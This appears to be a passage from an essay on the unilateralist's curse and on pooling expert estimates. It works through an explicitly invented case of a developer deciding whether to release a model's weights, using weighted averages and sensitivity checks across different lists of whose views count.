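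A larger group hardly helps fully rational actors who cannot communicate. In the example from *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, replacing the fifteen actors with an unlimited number would change the chance of taking a harmful step only from 43% to 42%, and the chance of missing a beneficial one from 18% to 19%. The confidence each actor requires before acting matters much more. If every actor in the unlimited group requires 70% confidence instead of 50%, the chance of taking a harmful step falls to 12% and the chance of missing a beneficial one rises to 69%.

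Sandberg (2012), in *Unilateralist*, ranked the rules for five actors by how much value each rule loses compared with someone who knows the truth, averaged over good and bad steps. Letting each actor follow its own estimate loses the most, followed by letting one actor decide, having everyone apply a higher threshold, taking a majority vote, and pooling the numerical estimates. Sandberg estimated that each of the first three improvements roughly halves the loss. An exact calculation gives somewhat smaller gains, with a majority vote losing about 25% as much as the first rule and pooling about 18%.

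Governments often use none of these rules. Armstrong describes international negotiations that drag on until all the powerful actors accept the result, at least grudgingly, though a few weaker objectors may be overruled. This avoids paralysis but gives weight to power, which doesn't measure how accurate an objector is or how much it stands to lose.

### An invented release

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and estimates the value of the release at +1. It starts by assuming that the values of such releases have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then collects estimates from five groups and assumes that errors are unrelated between groups. The labs' average includes the developer's own estimate, so the other three labs average +0.2.

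| Group | Average estimate | Typical error | Correlation within the group | Effective number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs | +0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.60 |
| One government institute with access to the model | −0.6 | 1 | none | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ten academics | −0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.89 |
| Four safety organisations | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| The public | −1 | 4 | not specified | 2 | 0.13 |

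Each weight is the group's effective number divided by the square of its typical error, which combines the two formulas introduced earlier. If x is a group's average and w its weight, the pooled value is

(sum of w × x over all groups) / (1 + sum of w)

The 1 is the weight of the starting assumption, which pulls the result towards zero. For the labs alone, the calculation is 1.6 × 0.4 / (1 + 1.6), or +0.25. The next table adds the groups one at a time. Its last column allows for the uncertainty that remains around each pooled value.

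| Whose estimates count | Pooled value | Chance that the release is beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | +0.50 | 76% |
| All four labs | +0.25 | 65% |
| Labs and institute | +0.01 | 51% |
| Also the academics | −0.07 | 44% |
| Also the safety organisations | −0.25 | 29% |
| Also the public | −0.27 | 27% |

A developer would publish the weights if it counted only capable actors but not if it counted everybody, with no arithmetic error in either case. Counting the institute removes nearly all of the case for release, even though it is a single body, because it has seen the model and its errors are independent of the labs'. Ten academics count for less than the institute because each makes larger errors.

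The public's average estimate of −1 is far below zero, but it lowers the pooled value by only 0.02. Even with an effective number of ten instead of two, the public would bring the result only to −0.33. The case for giving the public real influence on this release therefore rests mainly on its moral claim as the group that would bear the risk. Inflating its weight as evidence would be a poor way to recognise that claim, because the developer would then have to give the public the same weight when it was enthusiastic about a dangerous release.

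The rule matters in this case too. A plain average of the nineteen labs, institutes, academics and safety organisations, with one vote each, is −0.47, nearly twice as negative as the weighted result for the same nineteen. If every member of the public also had one vote, the plain average would be practically −1, whatever anyone else thought. If any capable actor may act alone, the developer publishes and the list makes no difference. The list also makes no difference under the rule William Saunders considered, of going ahead only with a 95% chance of doing net good, because even the developer's own estimate of that chance is only 76%.

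### Trying the verdict on several lists

Which group appears to change the decision depends partly on the order in which the table adds them. The table adds the institute before the academics, so the institute appears to bring the decision close to changing and the academics appear to change it. If the academics had joined the labs first, the value would have been +0.08, and adding the institute would have changed the decision. A fairer test starts from the full list and removes one group at a time.

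| Left out of the full list | Pooled value |
|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.27 |
| The other three labs | −0.22 |
| The institute | −0.19 |
| The academics | −0.24 |
| The safety organisations | −0.10 |
| The public | −0.25 |
| The institute and the safety organisations | +0.04 |

No single group decides the result. If the developer left out the safety organisations because worried people founded them, it would still find the release slightly harmful on balance. If it instead corrected for selection by raising the organisations' average from −1.5 to −0.5, the result would be −0.14, which leads to the same decision.

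The last row shows why removing groups one at a time is not enough. Leaving out both the institute and the safety organisations turns the value positive, and no other pair does. A developer could exclude the institute as too cautious and the safety organisations as self-selected, and defend each exclusion by saying that it doesn't change the decision on its own, even though the two together reverse it.

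Before collecting any estimates, the developer could write down a few defensible lists of whom to count, such as the capable actors, everyone who has tested the model, everyone with relevant expertise, and all of these plus the public. If every list supports release, the developer does not need to decide which one is right. In this case the lists disagree, and the only ones that clearly support release consist entirely of AI labs. Those labs make many of the same errors and are likely to share a commercial interest in publishing, so the developer would need a strong argument for counting only them. Without one, it should hold the weights back for now, because it can still publish them later but cannot recall them once they are out.

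That conclusion is tentative, since the full list still leaves a 27% chance that the release would do good. The developer should not call the result proof of danger, and should be willing to change its decision when it learns more.

### What a real developer would have to guess

A developer could find out how many actors it had asked, what they had answered and which of them had seen the test results. It would have to guess most of the other inputs, including each actor's typical error. The starting assumption about releases in general is also a judgement. If it were slightly more pessimistic, with a mean of −0.1, the combined result for the labs and the institute would be negative.

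The correlations are at least as uncertain. The labs and the institute together would give +0.09 if the correlation between the labs' errors were 0.2 instead of 0.5, and −0.04 if it were 0.8. Whether that list favours release therefore depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. The full list's result is less sensitive to the correlation. Even if the four labs judged entirely independently, which would give them as much weight as possible, the pooled value would still be −0.06.

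The assumption that different groups' errors are unrelated is almost certainly false. Academics and safety organisations read many of the same papers, and the institute may have used some of the labs' own tests. The developer can look at extreme cases to see how much this matters. If the academics had only repeated the safety organisations' arguments, the developer could drop the academics, and the result would move only from −0.27 to −0.24. If the institute had only repeated the labs' tests, its different conclusion from the same results would be harder to explain, and the developer should ask the institute how it reached that conclusion.

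The size of the correction for selection is also a guess. The developer added 1 to the safety organisations' average, but the full list would support publication only if it added about 2.2, which would make the organisations more favourable than the labs. The decision would therefore be the same even if the correction should have been twice as large.

When the lists disagree, better evidence may be more useful than further opinions. Ten more academics of the same kind would raise the academics' effective number only from 3.6 to 4.2. One new test of the model, with a typical error of 0.5 and independent of the groups' evidence, would have a weight of 4, almost as much as all five groups together. If it put the value of the release above about +0.35, it would reverse the decision based on the full list.
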